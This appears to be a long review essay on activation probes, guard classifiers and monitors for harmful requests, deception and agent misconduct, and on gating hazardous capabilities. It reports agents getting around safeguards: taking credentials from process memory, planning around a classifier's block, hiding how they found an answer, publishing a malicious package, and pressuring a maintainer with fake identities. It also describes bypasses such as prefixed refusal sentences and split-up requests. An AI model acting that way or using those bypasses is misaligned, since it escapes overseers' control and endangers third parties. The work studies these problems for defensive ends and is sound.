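### Asking for more than one alarming passage

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, went after false alarms more directly. Cunningham and Wei worked on this study too, so it amounts to a revision of the Anthropic probe by some of the same people. Its argument is that a loss weighted towards the most confident tokens still lets a few words decide the verdict. The replacement, SC-TopK, scores an exchange in training by its eight highest windows:

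exchange score = (sum of the eight largest *m*ₜ) / 8

An exchange whose windows score 3, −1, −1 and −1 looks more dangerous than one whose windows all score 1 if only the highest window counts, but less dangerous if the top three are averaged (0.33 against 1). SC-TopK also adds a penalty when the suspicious windows of a harmless training exchange have very uneven scores, which discourages isolated spikes. Applying the same penalty to harmful exchanges usually made detection worse, perhaps because the telling passages in a harmful conversation can be far apart.

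The requirement is weaker than it sounds because the windows overlap. A new window starts at every token, so eight neighbouring windows of 16 tokens cover only 23 tokens, and one long alarming sentence can account for all eight.

He and colleagues mostly report a version of AUROC restricted to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. It is roughly the average detection rate over that range, and guessing would score about 2%. For a probe on Qwen3-8B, the results in biology were:

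| Test exchanges | Anthropic's earlier method | SC-TopK |
|---|---|---|
| attacks against ordinary conversations | 87% | 94% |
| violating against non-violating biology conversations | about 35% | 67% |

Both methods did much worse when all the conversations were about biology, and the earlier method lost most of its value. SC-TopK's advantage was therefore largest on these conversations, where it matters most for biologists. The conversations include the model's replies, but He and colleagues describe them only as violating a policy or not. A violation may be in the user's request, so the result isn't clean evidence about what the model wrote.

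The chemistry data come closer to matched pairs. In the work by He and colleagues, a language model combined a rule about chemical weapons, a persona and a persuasive circumstance, then wrote two questions for each combination, one asking for prohibited information and one asking a legitimate question on a related topic. Training on these pairs should make a probe rely less on the subject. But the training items are single questions without answers, so the probe can learn only what act is requested.

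A probe trained this way on Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.9% when the harmless items were school and college exam questions, 81% when they were graduate-level science questions, and 68% when they were chemistry questions that real people had asked a chatbot. Some of this loss can be avoided by reading the activations at a different point. Monitors usually read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. He et al. instead read the output of one part of each layer before the model added it to that total, which raised chemistry scores by 7 to 12 points across three models.

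Another of their tests is close to what philosophers call mention. They wrote 448 prompts that placed 64 terms associated with biological weapons in innocent settings, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and questions about word origins. All the probes ranked these prompts less well than the usual test items. SC-TopK beat the earlier method by 1.5 AUROC points on one model and 2.7 on another. A fine-tuned text classifier got worse by about as much as the probes did, so probes that read activations are not especially prone to this error.

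He and colleagues include an example passage, apparently from a model's reply, on how laboratory robots control bacterial doses and infection times. The earlier probes raised a false alarm on it, and SC-TopK did not. But most of the probes failed on advice about *Plague Inc.*, a video game in which the player spreads a disease. He and colleagues also acknowledge that SC-TopK gets worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms. This is predictable because SC-TopK looks for sustained evidence, and experts also stay on the subject.

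### Refusals and critiques

A probe that tracked what the model was doing would not fire when the model refused a request for a nerve agent, or when it listed the errors in someone else's recipe without correcting them. None of these three studies reports how often its probes fire in such cases. Cunningham and colleagues filtered refusals out of their attack data, and Kramár and colleagues did not read replies.

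The labels may not even require a probe to stay inactive during a refusal. He et al. compared SC-TopK with a text classifier, which they instructed to answer "yes" if a conversation links biological agents to deliberate harm or gives actionable guidance. A refused request for a weapon arguably meets the first condition and clearly fails the second. A probe trained on labels like these would correctly fire throughout the refusal. An operator looking for malicious users might want this, but it would not show whether the model had helped.

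The opposite mistake is to treat words of refusal as proof that a reply is safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied this mistake in nine guard models, which are text classifiers such as WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. They added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to harmful replies and changed nothing else, so the replies were just as usable as before.

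WildGuard originally flagged 67% of 282 harmful replies. When each of three refusal sentences was tried at the start of the replies, at least one changed the verdict from harmful to harmless for 38% of the 282, so WildGuard lost more than half of its detections. Neutral sentences, such as one about the capital of France, changed under 1% of verdicts. More complete refusals changed more verdicts, from 5% for "I cannot" alone to 38% for a full apology. Llama Guard 3 was less affected, at 6% for the larger version and 18% for the smaller.

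A likely reason is WildGuard's training data, which contain 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "harmless". The guard never had to learn that a reply can refuse and then comply. Two guards trained on a collection with more varied safe replies, including explanations of possible harms and offers of other help, changed their verdicts only about 5% of the time, hardly more than with neutral sentences. Those guards also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

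Feng and colleagues then searched seven of the guards for the components responsible for the shortcut. Switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the attention heads and neurons cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16% to 3%. The five guards that also classify whether a reply is a refusal remained about as good at recognising real refusals, so the shortcut and this ability evidently rely on partly different components.

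All of this concerns guards that read finished text. Feng and colleagues didn't test activation probes, but a probe could easily learn the same shortcut from the same labels. Reading activations token by token offers some protection, because high scores later in the reply can still trigger a flag after an opening refusal. That protection is incomplete because the later activations also depend on the earlier refusal.

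Compliant wording might cause the reverse error. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) reported that a probe applied during the reply fired on compliant phrasing even after harmless requests. But according to a November 2026 note, errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported.

A direct test would have one model write a hazardous procedure, explain it in general terms, critique a flawed version and refuse to provide it, with the same probe applied to all four replies. None of the studies described here ran such a test. The paired conversations in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* come closest, but they contrast only compliance with refusal.

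### Labels for single sentences

A finer test would also need more than one label per exchange. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels individual sentences, though only in the reasoning that models write before they answer, not in the answers themselves. It covers 1,018 pieces of reasoning that went wrong at least in part, drawn from four open models, and gives each of the 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels. Some labels mark steps in carrying out a harmful task, such as breaking it into stages or supplying technical details. Others mark excuses for helping, or signs of caution. Eight people labelled 691 sentences with good agreement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set using their labels as examples.

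Linear probes separated harmful from safe sentences well, with a macro F1 above 0.85. Macro F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, weights all labels equally, and has a maximum of 1. With all 16 labels, the probes scored only 0.46 to 0.50. A small language model fine-tuned to label the sentences from their text scored 0.64, so the text was more useful than the activations for the finer distinctions. The correct label was among the probes' top five guesses about 97% of the time, which suggests that the activations contain relevant information that the probes couldn't reliably use to pick the right label.

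Some of the labels depend on what the model writes next. The sentence "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as acknowledging a risk if the model goes on to refuse, and as a show of safety if it goes on to help. A probe that reads the sentence as the model writes it can tell which label applies only if the activations already reflect the model's plan. A text classifier that waits for the rest of the passage avoids this problem because the text shows whether the model refused or helped.

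There may also be little warning before the model starts to do harm. In about 70% of the traces that reached harmful execution, the five sentences beforehand contained neither a sign of caution nor an excuse for helping. A monitor usually could not have relied on these signs and would have had to recognise the first harmful sentence itself.

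## Do activations tell misconduct from talk about misconduct?

A model can also misbehave without being asked to, for example by lying to a user or deleting files it was told to leave alone. This gives a second test of whether activations separate doing something from discussing it, because a model that can deceive people or break rules can also talk or read about deception and rule-breaking. The evidence also has an advantage over most tests of hazardous requests, because researchers usually label what the model said or did rather than what a user asked for.

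### Lies and confessions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could detect when Llama-3.3-70B was deceiving people. They trained it on simple statements of fact, each used twice as Llama's reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the reply. Because the reply was the same both times, the probe couldn't rely on its vocabulary.

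They then applied the probe to more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. It separated deceptive from honest replies with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. In these tests Llama had actually deceived someone, at least within the scenario, so the results are evidence about engaging in deception rather than discussing it.

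In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of its own study, Apollo Research reports that GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes just by reading the transcripts. The activations may therefore not have contained anything that the text lacked. The probe also sometimes fired when Llama honestly confessed to an earlier deception, which is discussing deception rather than deceiving. Apollo Research noticed that the probe fired far less on ordinary chat, and suggested that it may partly detect "deception-related" text.

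Neither headline figure would reveal this problem. Suppose 99% of ordinary chat scores below 1, honest replies about a suspicious trade score 2, confessions score 3 and lies score 4. A threshold of 1 flags only 1% of chat and catches every lie, and the AUROC for lies against honest replies is a perfect 1.0. But that threshold also flags every confession and every honest reply about the trade. A threshold of 3.5 would remove these false alarms, but the chat data gives no reason to choose it, because ordinary chat rarely mentions deception.

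Confessions may be rare in ordinary chat, but they matter a lot when an AI agent reports on its own work. An operator who shut down every flagged agent would shut down some that had admitted a mistake.

Apollo Research also trained a probe on role-play scenarios. It separated honest from deceptive replies well, but it didn't separate deceptive replies from ordinary chat. Another probe read the activations after a follow-up exchange in which the model denied that its last reply was deceptive. This probe separated deceptive replies from ordinary chat almost perfectly, but a probe that detected only the topic of deception would also pass that test. The summary gives no figures for either probe's results on confessions.

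### Instructions, beliefs and acts

A probe trained on contrasting instructions may detect the instruction rather than the deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined this on Gemma 2 9B in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*. They left out the last five tokens of each training reply, so the training text included "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%.

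Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive. But the researchers supplied the words and the model never chose to say them, so the probes may instead be detecting that the model has been told to deceive.

They also wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, including white lies, evasion and concealment. On ten collections of Gemma's own replies, the best specific probe for each collection had an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the generic probe. Some of that gain is probably luck, because they picked the best probe after seeing the results. The generic probe scored only 0.52 at detecting deliberate underperformance, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had detected it very well in a much larger model.

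The generic probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, so it may respond to untruth regardless of its purpose. In another case, the model was playing a role in which loyalty to an organisation conflicted with honesty. The model told the truth, but the generic probe flagged the reply as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified it correctly. On the collection that contained such cases, the generic probe had an AUROC of 0.37, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. They didn't test any of the probes on agents.

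Researchers train other probes to detect belief, using true and false statements, and use them as lie detectors. This assumes that a deceptive model says things it represents as false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) points out that people can deceive without saying anything false. For example, someone asked what industry the chip company Broadcom works in could mislead by replying, truthfully, that it originally made LEDs.

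Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that wasn't false. Given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma 2 9B picked the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B picked it 67 times. Berger then ran all the answers through three models and applied probes trained on separate statements from Wikipedia.

| Model | Form of the training and test statements | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
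|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | after a question | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | after a question | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | after a question | 65% | 82% | 19% |

When the statements stood alone, the probes caught far more lies than misleading answers. This is consistent with the probes tracking whether the model represents a statement as false, rather than whether the statement is meant to mislead. Putting each statement after a question narrowed the gap, and reversed it for Mistral. Berger suggests that these probes may pick up deceptiveness as well as falsity. They may also just detect that an answer doesn't fit its question, in which case they would flag an honest person who changes the subject. Berger supplied the answers, so the test doesn't show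 what happens when a model decides to mislead someone.

A model might also do something hostile while representing it as right. For *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained small models to insult users who asked about losing weight. One version was simply hostile, and another treated the hostility as a way of protecting the user. Both insulted users in at least 94% of the relevant conversations. At the middle layers of Mistral 7B, a probe for dangerous intent flagged the simply hostile version 96% of the time and the other version 21%. Haralambiev concludes that such probes detect an inner conflict about the act, and so miss models without one.

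The evidence for this is thin. The same probe flagged the original Mistral, which never insulted anyone, 33% of the time at those layers and more often at others. The results also depended on the exact wording of the model's reasons, so they are weak evidence that it sincerely believed those reasons. Haralambiev proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is complex enough to look random, but a question about weight is a very simple trigger, and the insult is visible in the reply. The worry still applies to hazardous requests. If a fraudster's cover story leads a model to treat a phishing email as staff training, a probe that depends on conflict would have little to detect.

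### What was active when an agent broke the rules

Agents offer a cleaner test, because their tool calls are definite acts. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes what its researchers found in the activations when early versions did things that users hadn't wanted. (Anthropic believes that the final version did such things much less often.)

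Anthropic searched training transcripts using sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation fell in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic discarded the groups in which a feature had fired only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. The features alone therefore couldn't separate misconduct from talk about it. The system card doesn't give the share of transcripts discarded.

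The remaining cases included some real misconduct. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired as the model searched the computer for files showing how its work would be graded. In another, a feature for guilt fired when the model emptied some files because it had no tool for deleting them. The missing tool was a bug in the exercise, and emptying the files was a valid solution, so an operator might reasonably call this a false alarm.

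In one session from Anthropic's internal use, the model needed credentials that it didn't have. After the user insisted that it had managed before, it tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for security risks and data leaks fired at the first step and grew stronger as the search went on. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to turn the activations at one token into a short written description. The verbalizer's output described an attempt to extract secrets. But according to Anthropic, neither method gave clear evidence that the model represented its actions as wrong, as opposed to risky.

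In a second session, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. A "policy violation" feature fired when the model tried to add the setting, and again when it acknowledged that the classifier had been right to stop it. The deception probe had a similar problem with confessions.

The model then planned a way around the block, and features for evasion and secrecy fired even though its text mentioned neither. This result is better for monitoring, because a search for alarming words would have found nothing. Yet the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, but not whether the model thinks this is wrong.

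The clearest separation comes from a session in which a model found the answer to its task by accident. The answer was in database records it had been told not to read. While fixing something else, the model ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests that it had not meant to find the answer. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly. When the model then used the answer and disguised its source, features for avoiding suspicion fired too. The activations therefore differed between the innocent act and the dishonest one. But the model also reasoned openly about how to avoid looking suspicious, so the dishonest part was visible in the text.

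These are all selected cases, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the same features fire in sessions where nothing goes wrong. Anthropic also made a more systematic comparison, using real sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It compared the activations just before the destructive act with those in similar sessions where the model stopped to think. Before destructive acts, patterns for positive emotions such as calm were stronger on average, and patterns for negative emotions and careful thinking were weaker.

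Adding the patterns artificially had matching effects. Making the model calmer reduced its deliberation and led to more destructive acts, while making it more frustrated or cautious did the opposite. These patterns aren't about deletion, so a lecture on deleting files shouldn't activate them just because of its topic. But they would be a poor way to detect misconduct by themselves, because a calm model is usually doing nothing wrong. Anthropic reports average differences, but not how well the patterns would predict a single act.

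### A feature that can encourage or prevent the act

In the session where the model hunted for credentials, Anthropic found that moderately strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search for them less often, usually because it called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the model didn't seem to consider the risky approach and instead worked on the task by ordinary means.

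In some other sessions, moderately strengthening the feature made the unwanted act more common, while strengthening it further made the model refuse. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the forbidden act and a negative judgment of it. A weak signal may activate the idea, while a strong one may also trigger refusal. The feature's direction was slightly similar to those for hatred, disgust and rage, which fits this explanation, but the cosine similarity was only 0.13 for the top three.

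A higher reading on a monitor therefore need not indicate a higher risk. Suppose the chance of the act is 10% when the feature's strength is 0, 40% at a strength of 2, and 5% at a strength of 5, where the model is most likely to refuse. A threshold of 1 would flag the cases at strengths 2 and 5, and a threshold of 4 would flag only the likely refusal. An alarm limited to the middle range would work in this example, but the same range would have to work across tasks, and Anthropic found different patterns in different sessions.

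The feature may have a different effect when it activates naturally than when it is artificially amplified. In the credentials session, a closely related feature peaked as the model proposed its riskiest step, and the model went ahead. In Claude 3 Sonnet, amplifying the scam-email feature to an extreme level produced a scam email rather than a refusal, so the effect evidently depends on the model or the feature as well as on the level of amplification.

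### Condemning an attack and carrying it out

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running cybersecurity exercises with AI agents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts at two exercises.

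In the most serious sequence, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. Scientific American reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. According to Axios, the institute wasn't yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

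Anthropic examined a similar question in an assessment of four other incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was doing an exercise that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The model published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model mostly wrote that it was in a simulation. At one point it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would be a real attack and not okay, then decided that the internet it had reached was probably simulated.

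Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of its steps. When Anthropic replayed one step with stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replies that acknowledged it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route.

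These replays concern behaviour, not activations, but they matter for monitoring agents by their judgment of harm. The model could condemn an attack on a real repository and still carry one out. It may never have judged this particular attack harmful, because it had taken the target to be simulated, or it may have judged the attack harmful without that changing what it did. A probe for harm could miss the attack in the first case and catch it in the second. But a probe that caught it would presumably also fire when the model was only answering a question about such an attack.

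### Turning activations into text

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5's activations contradicted what it wrote. For this, Anthropic used a tool it had introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The tool translates activations into paragraphs of ordinary language. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need a label chosen in advance, so it might describe a kind of misconduct that nobody had thought to look for.

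The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 steps. In 44 of those (19%), the translated activations indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. A second tool compares activations with those that usually come before a particular word. It detected signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of the positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results may reflect doubts that the model didn't express, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive by themselves.

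When Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions by arguing that its actions were harmless, the translated activations sometimes described it as building a justification for carrying on. This happened reliably in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). The model may have been rationalising, but it was also writing an argument for carrying on, so the translations may "simply describe what the text says", as Anthropic acknowledges.

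A comparison with another model is inconclusive. In 210 answers, an internal research model said that it wouldn't attack real targets and then continued anyway, and 10 of these answers showed reliable signs of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. There may have been only 15 of these, if they were the remaining answers to the same question. At a rate of 10 in 210, we would expect fewer than one case among 15 answers, so finding none is little evidence of a difference.

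The system card for Mythos Preview contains a larger comparison, on a harmless subject. Anthropic used the activation verbalizer to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested. It first removed conversations that mentioned testing, because the verbalizer might otherwise have just repeated the text. In the remaining conversations, 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits showed signs of this awareness, mostly without any mention of it in the reply, compared with 0.3% of about 2,700 turns from real internal use. So the verbalizer did not mention tests indiscriminately, although it might mention them more often in high-stakes conversations from real use. Its results agreed only weakly with those of a probe for the same awareness.

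These tools can also produce false details, so Anthropic gives more weight to a concept that appears at several tokens or that two methods both find. Repetition is good evidence that the concept is present in the activations, but a model reading a long report about a break-in would also represent break-ins at many tokens. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says it trusts the interpretability results less than the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, mainly because researchers have more experience with the latter.

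Written reasoning can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic found that its new monitors of model reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's arguments led them to classify the environment as simulated. The translated activations suggested otherwise in some places, but Anthropic did not treat them as decisive.

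## Can activation monitors decide who gets a hazardous capability?

Anthropic releases its strongest model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which have the same weights. Anyone can use Fable, but classifiers stop it from doing certain work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. This is capability-gated deployment, in which a developer allows a hazardous capability for some users or uses and blocks or downgrades it for others.

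This gate includes a probe on the model's activations, and the evidence supports using one to flag conversations for closer review. It is much harder to justify letting a probe alone decide which of those conversations to block, and no probe can establish who is asking.

### From watching to blocking

When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, it used cyber probes to monitor three categories of use, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the system card's chapter on cybersecurity. Prohibited uses, such as developing a computer worm, have virtually no benign purpose. High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, have some benign purposes but could do serious harm. Other dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, are often benign. Anthropic didn't block flagged uses in any category, because the users were trusted defenders. For later models on general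 release, it planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk dual uses.

Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic by then sorted cyber activity into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and that Fable 5 blocked the two most dangerous. When a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time), and the app shows the user which model replied. Software that calls Fable directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback.

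Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes the new classifiers as detecting "topics", including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In it, Anthropic also acknowledges putting coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his initial testing Fable 5 passed routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. That is one person's first impression, but it is what one would expect from a classifier that responds to topics.

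Some of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the benign and low-risk requests that it blocks out of caution, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. If clearly harmful requests score 8 or more and the threshold is 6, everything between 6 and 8 is margin. The margin is meant to catch harmful requests that score lower than they should. A jailbreak that lowers a request's score from 9 to 7 would get past a threshold of 8 but not one of 6.

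For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic again chose a wider margin because the model was better at hacking, and it expected to keep blocking some benign uses. It relaxed one rule, so that Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships. Anthropic reasons that attackers are more likely to have only the compiled program. A monitor can apply this rule easily because it depends on the material in the conversation, not on the user's purpose. The rule will sometimes be wrong, for example when a hospital needs to check an old device but has only the compiled program because the maker has closed down.

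The margin has shrunk since the launch of Fable 5, most visibly in biology. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August by consulting experts on changes to the classifier's written rules and retraining the classifier on new data. Anthropic still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, which followed in November, produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%.

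Anthropic considers the Fable 5.2 safeguards as robust as the previous ones. If that is right, and users made similar requests of both versions, Anthropic now thinks it can safely answer more than half of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked.

### Finding the subject and judging the use

The cyber safeguards in Fable 5.1 work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's activations on all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads the escalated conversation, and the outputs of both determine whether to block. Anthropic trained these classifiers on whole exchanges, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model uses tools, so they cover more than the single requests used in most published tests.

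This arrangement uses probes for what they do well. Schwarz's probes rarely missed a harmful request among his matched pairs, but most of them flagged nearly all the legitimate requests on the same subjects. They would be terrible at making the final decision, but they are close to what the operator wants for finding conversations about malware, which include an analyst's legitimate questions. The harder judgement, whether the analyst is getting an explanation or a weapon, is left mostly to a model that reads the text.

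The decision may not depend entirely on that model. Anthropic modelled the design on its constitutional classifiers, which combine the probe's score with the text classifier's. Anthropic hasn't published how Fable weights the two scores, but suppose it gives the probe 55% of the weight, as the system by Cunningham and colleagues does. A lecture on malware with a probe score of 0.9 and a text score of 0.2 would then get a combined score of 0.585. A threshold of 0.5 would block it even though the text classifier rated it harmless.

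OpenAI has used a similar division of labour in biology. Its GPT-5 system card (2025) describes a fast filter that checks whether content concerns biology and, if so, passes it to a reasoning model, which decides what kind of help the reply contains. OpenAI also has trusted-access programmes that loosen restrictions for vetted users. Its description doesn't mention activations at either stage, so the division of labour doesn't depend on them. The main benefit of using a probe as the subject filter is that it takes less compute.

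The clearest confirmation that Anthropic's own safeguards monitor activations is for cybersecurity, in Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1. The Fable system cards mention classifiers for biology but don't specify their inputs, and Pogorelec describes Fable 5.2's safeguards only as "safety classifiers". Both sets of classifiers may well include probes, since Cunningham and colleagues built their probes to catch requests about biological and chemical weapons, among others.

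The two-stage design has a gap that better classifiers may not close. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits out of Fable 5.1 and never got a complete one from Fable alone. But in ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explaining a class of vulnerability, writing a fix, or building a small general-purpose tool. They never told Fable the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions succeeded because a weaker model supplied the steps that turned the pieces into a working exploit.

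Much of what Fable contributed in those sessions was discussion or harmless code, so even a monitor that classified each conversation perfectly would have let it through. The hazardous result existed only after somebody combined the pieces elsewhere. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided, so the extra danger from Fable may have been small. The extra danger might not be small if the gap between the strong model and the weak one were bigger.

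### An illustrative day of traffic

How much a probe's errors matter depends on how rare misuse is. Imagine a service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 100,000 are legitimate requests on the same subject. These volumes are invented. For the error rates, take the probe with the fewest false alarms in Schwarz's main table, which caught 94.3% of the harmful requests and flagged 68.6% of the legitimate ones:

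harmful requests flagged: 0.943 × 1,000 = 943

legitimate requests flagged: 0.686 × 100,000 = 68,600

share of these flags that are right: 943 / (943 + 68,600) ≈ 1.4%

This leaves out the other 9,899,000 requests. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% on those would add about 9,900 flags and lower the share to 1.2%.

Schwarz made his pairs difficult, so a real service would probably do better. He also found a better probe, which caught the same share of harmful requests and flagged 12.9% of the legitimate ones. A service could also keep the poor probe and send everything it flags to a second check. The second check in the table is hypothetical and confirms 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the legitimate ones.

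| What stops a request | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| probe with 68.6% false positives | 943 | 68,600 | 1.4% |
| probe with 12.9% false positives | 943 | 12,900 | 6.8% |
| probe with 1% false positives | 943 | 1,000 | 49% |
| the first probe, then a second check | 849 | 1,372 | 38% |

The probe alone would be useless for blocking, but adding the second check makes the system workable. The second check reviews only 69,543 requests, about 0.7% of the day's traffic, and clears 98% of the legitimate users whom the probe flagged. It also lets through 94 harmful requests, in addition to the 57 the probe missed.

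The most doubtful assumption is that the second check would wrongly confirm only 2% of the legitimate requests it receives. Those requests have already set off one alarm, so they are probably the ones most likely to set off any monitor. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of them, it would stop 13,720 legitimate requests a day, and only about 6% of its stops would be correct.

People couldn't do the second check at this scale. At five minutes per flag, reviewing 69,543 flags would take about 720 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing the 2,221 flags that remain after the second check in the table would take about 23 people.

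### What to do with a flag

An operator doesn't have to block what a monitor flags, and the choice of response determines how many errors the monitor can afford.

| Response | When the flag is wrong | When the flag is right | Error it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| block | the user gets nothing | the user gets nothing | neither, so it needs an accurate monitor |
| downgrade | the user gets a weaker answer | the misuser gets a weaker answer too | some false alarms |
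| escalate | a short delay and some extra computation | the second check decides | many false alarms, few misses |
| log | the operator keeps a record | the help has already arrived | many false alarms, if the harm is slow or repeated |
| ask for credentials | professionals have to prove who they are | strangers stop, impostors may not | false alarms on people who can prove who they are |

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is only as safe as that model. Anthropic found that its classifiers fired consistently on its cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. It concluded that Fable gave users no more help with hacking than they could already get. A user flagged by mistake loses the difference in capability between the two models. That loss shrinks as the fallback improves, and for biology the fallback is now the newer Opus 5. But users the monitor flags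 correctly get the better model too.

Logging suits abuse that is visible only across many requests, such as the split-up attacks on Fable 5.1. Anthropic keeps Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the stated purposes include catching abuse spread over several requests and reducing false alarms. Logging reduces privacy for every customer, including those no monitor ever flags. It also doesn't help when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

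Anthropic also limits what people can do with the strong model instead of who can reach it. Business customers outside the vetting programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks fixes. This lets them use the model to find flaws without giving them an open-ended chat where they could ask for an exploit.

### Choosing a threshold

Any response needs a threshold score to trigger it, and a good AUROC doesn't help much in choosing one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds for monitors on four tasks, aiming for false-alarm rates of at most 5% and 10%. Two of the tasks were to recognise high-stakes requests and to predict refusals. The other two were to predict what an AI agent would do, so those results concern actions and not just requests.

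| Task | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise high-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| predict a refusal | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| predict that an agent will obey a hidden command | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |

(The monitors in the first two rows combined activations with text. The one in the last row used only activations, and its AUROC is for single attempts, while the detection rates are for cases with ten attempts each.)

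The monitor in the last row caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the command at least once. Other monitors on the same task raised too many false alarms. Gao set their thresholds to keep the false alarm rate to 10%, but it was 19–20% on the test cases, because these evidently differed from the cases used to set the thresholds.

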